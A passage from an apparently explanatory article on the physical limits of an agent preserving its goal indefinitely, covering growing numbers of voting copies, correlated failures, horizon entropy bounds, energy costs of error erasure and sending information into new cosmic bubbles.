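| 11 to 100 | 7 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 9 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% |
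| 1,001 to 10,000 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0004% |
| All later years | 13, 15, 17, … | Keeps falling | 0.0002% |

Each period is about ten times as long as the one before, but the yearly risk falls more than tenfold, so the total risk stays finite. The risk of ever losing the goal is about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. An agent that stayed at five copies would have an even chance of losing the goal within about 70,000 years.

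The growing scheme needs only 27 copies after a trillion years and 203 after 10¹⁰⁰ years. Slower growth can fail, because at this error rate the agent has to add about one and a half copies on average for each tenfold increase in age. If it added only one, the risks would add up to infinity.

The weak point is again the assumption that copies fail independently. Eubanks notes that any constant yearly risk of an event that destroys every copy, such as a comet impact, reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero. Such risks must also shrink fast enough to have a finite total, as must the risk that the voting system fails and the risk that Dyson's alarm clock fails during each successive sleep. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest that the number of independent systems managing the copies should also grow with the logarithm of time. They expect that, in practice, outside events that strike every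 copy will limit how long the information survives.

Majority voting is also more sensitive to shared failures than simple survival. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fixed fraction of the copies always fail together. If one survivor can restore the rest, logarithmic growth in the number of copies is enough even when that fraction is 90%, though the agent needs about ten times as many. With voting, a group containing more than half the copies can overwrite the others with its error, and if the chance of this stays constant, adding copies doesn't help.

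Eubanks writes that an agent that can't copy itself can also try to predict and avoid dangers more and more accurately. He warns that this becomes difficult if the agent can modify itself, and connects the difficulty to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

### What a cosmic horizon allows

A scheme that adds copies forever needs unlimited room to store them. Noyes and Lindesay, in *Scientific Eschatology* (2005), point out that a region bounded by a horizon doesn't have it. With a cosmological constant, the entropy of the region inside the horizon can't exceed

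S = kπR² / L²

where R is the distance to the horizon and L is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Noyes and Lindesay put the horizon at 16.6 billion light years, which gives a capacity of about 4 × 10¹²² bits. This limit counts every possible arrangement of everything inside the horizon, so it applies to analogue and quantum memories as well as digital ones.

The number of copies must therefore eventually stop growing. From then on, if each copy still has a constant chance of corruption, the yearly risk can't fall below some fixed level, and the chance of keeping the goal forever is zero. Noyes and Lindesay add that a system with finitely many states eventually returns to earlier ones, which would erase any record made in between.

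Energy would run out long before space did. At Finnveden's assumed flip rate, keeping 25 copies of each bit and taking a daily vote among them would probably keep his petabyte free of errors for 3 × 10¹⁰⁹ years. Over that time, the agent would have to erase about 10¹²⁰ bits of information about which copies had flipped, which is roughly what Krauss and Starkman's limit allows. This time is an upper limit because it assumes that the agent uses energy for nothing else, that all errors are independent and that matter itself lasts.

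Noyes and Lindesay hoped to avoid the shortage by running an engine on heat from the horizon. Krauss and Starkman had already argued against this. An engine needs somewhere colder to send its waste heat, and cooling anything below the horizon's temperature takes more energy than the engine could return.

With a cosmological constant, an agent might keep a goal for a very long time but not forever. If dark energy fades, the horizon's limits may no longer apply. But Krauss and Starkman argue that even then an agent could gather only a finite amount of matter, so it could store only a limited number of digital copies. To keep the goal forever, it would need an analogue memory that grew as the universe expanded, and nobody has shown how to correct errors in such a memory.

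In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* (2000), Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues accept that no civilisation can last forever and ask whether one could pass on its knowledge instead. In some theories, a universe with a cosmological constant occasionally produces a small bubble that grows into a new region with its own galaxies. A civilisation could put a message, or even a device for rebuilding an approximation of itself, in a strong container and hope that a bubble swallows it. But black holes would form at random about e^(10¹²²) times as often as bubbles, and one would almost certainly swallow the container first.

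A civilisation could instead try to create a new region by making matter collapse around the container. The container would have to be small enough to survive the region's violent early expansion, which limits its contents to between 10¹³ and 10⁶⁸ bits in the usual models. Even 10¹³ bits is far more than most statements of a goal would need. However, each attempt is so unlikely to succeed that the civilisation would need far more attempts than there are particles in the visible universe.
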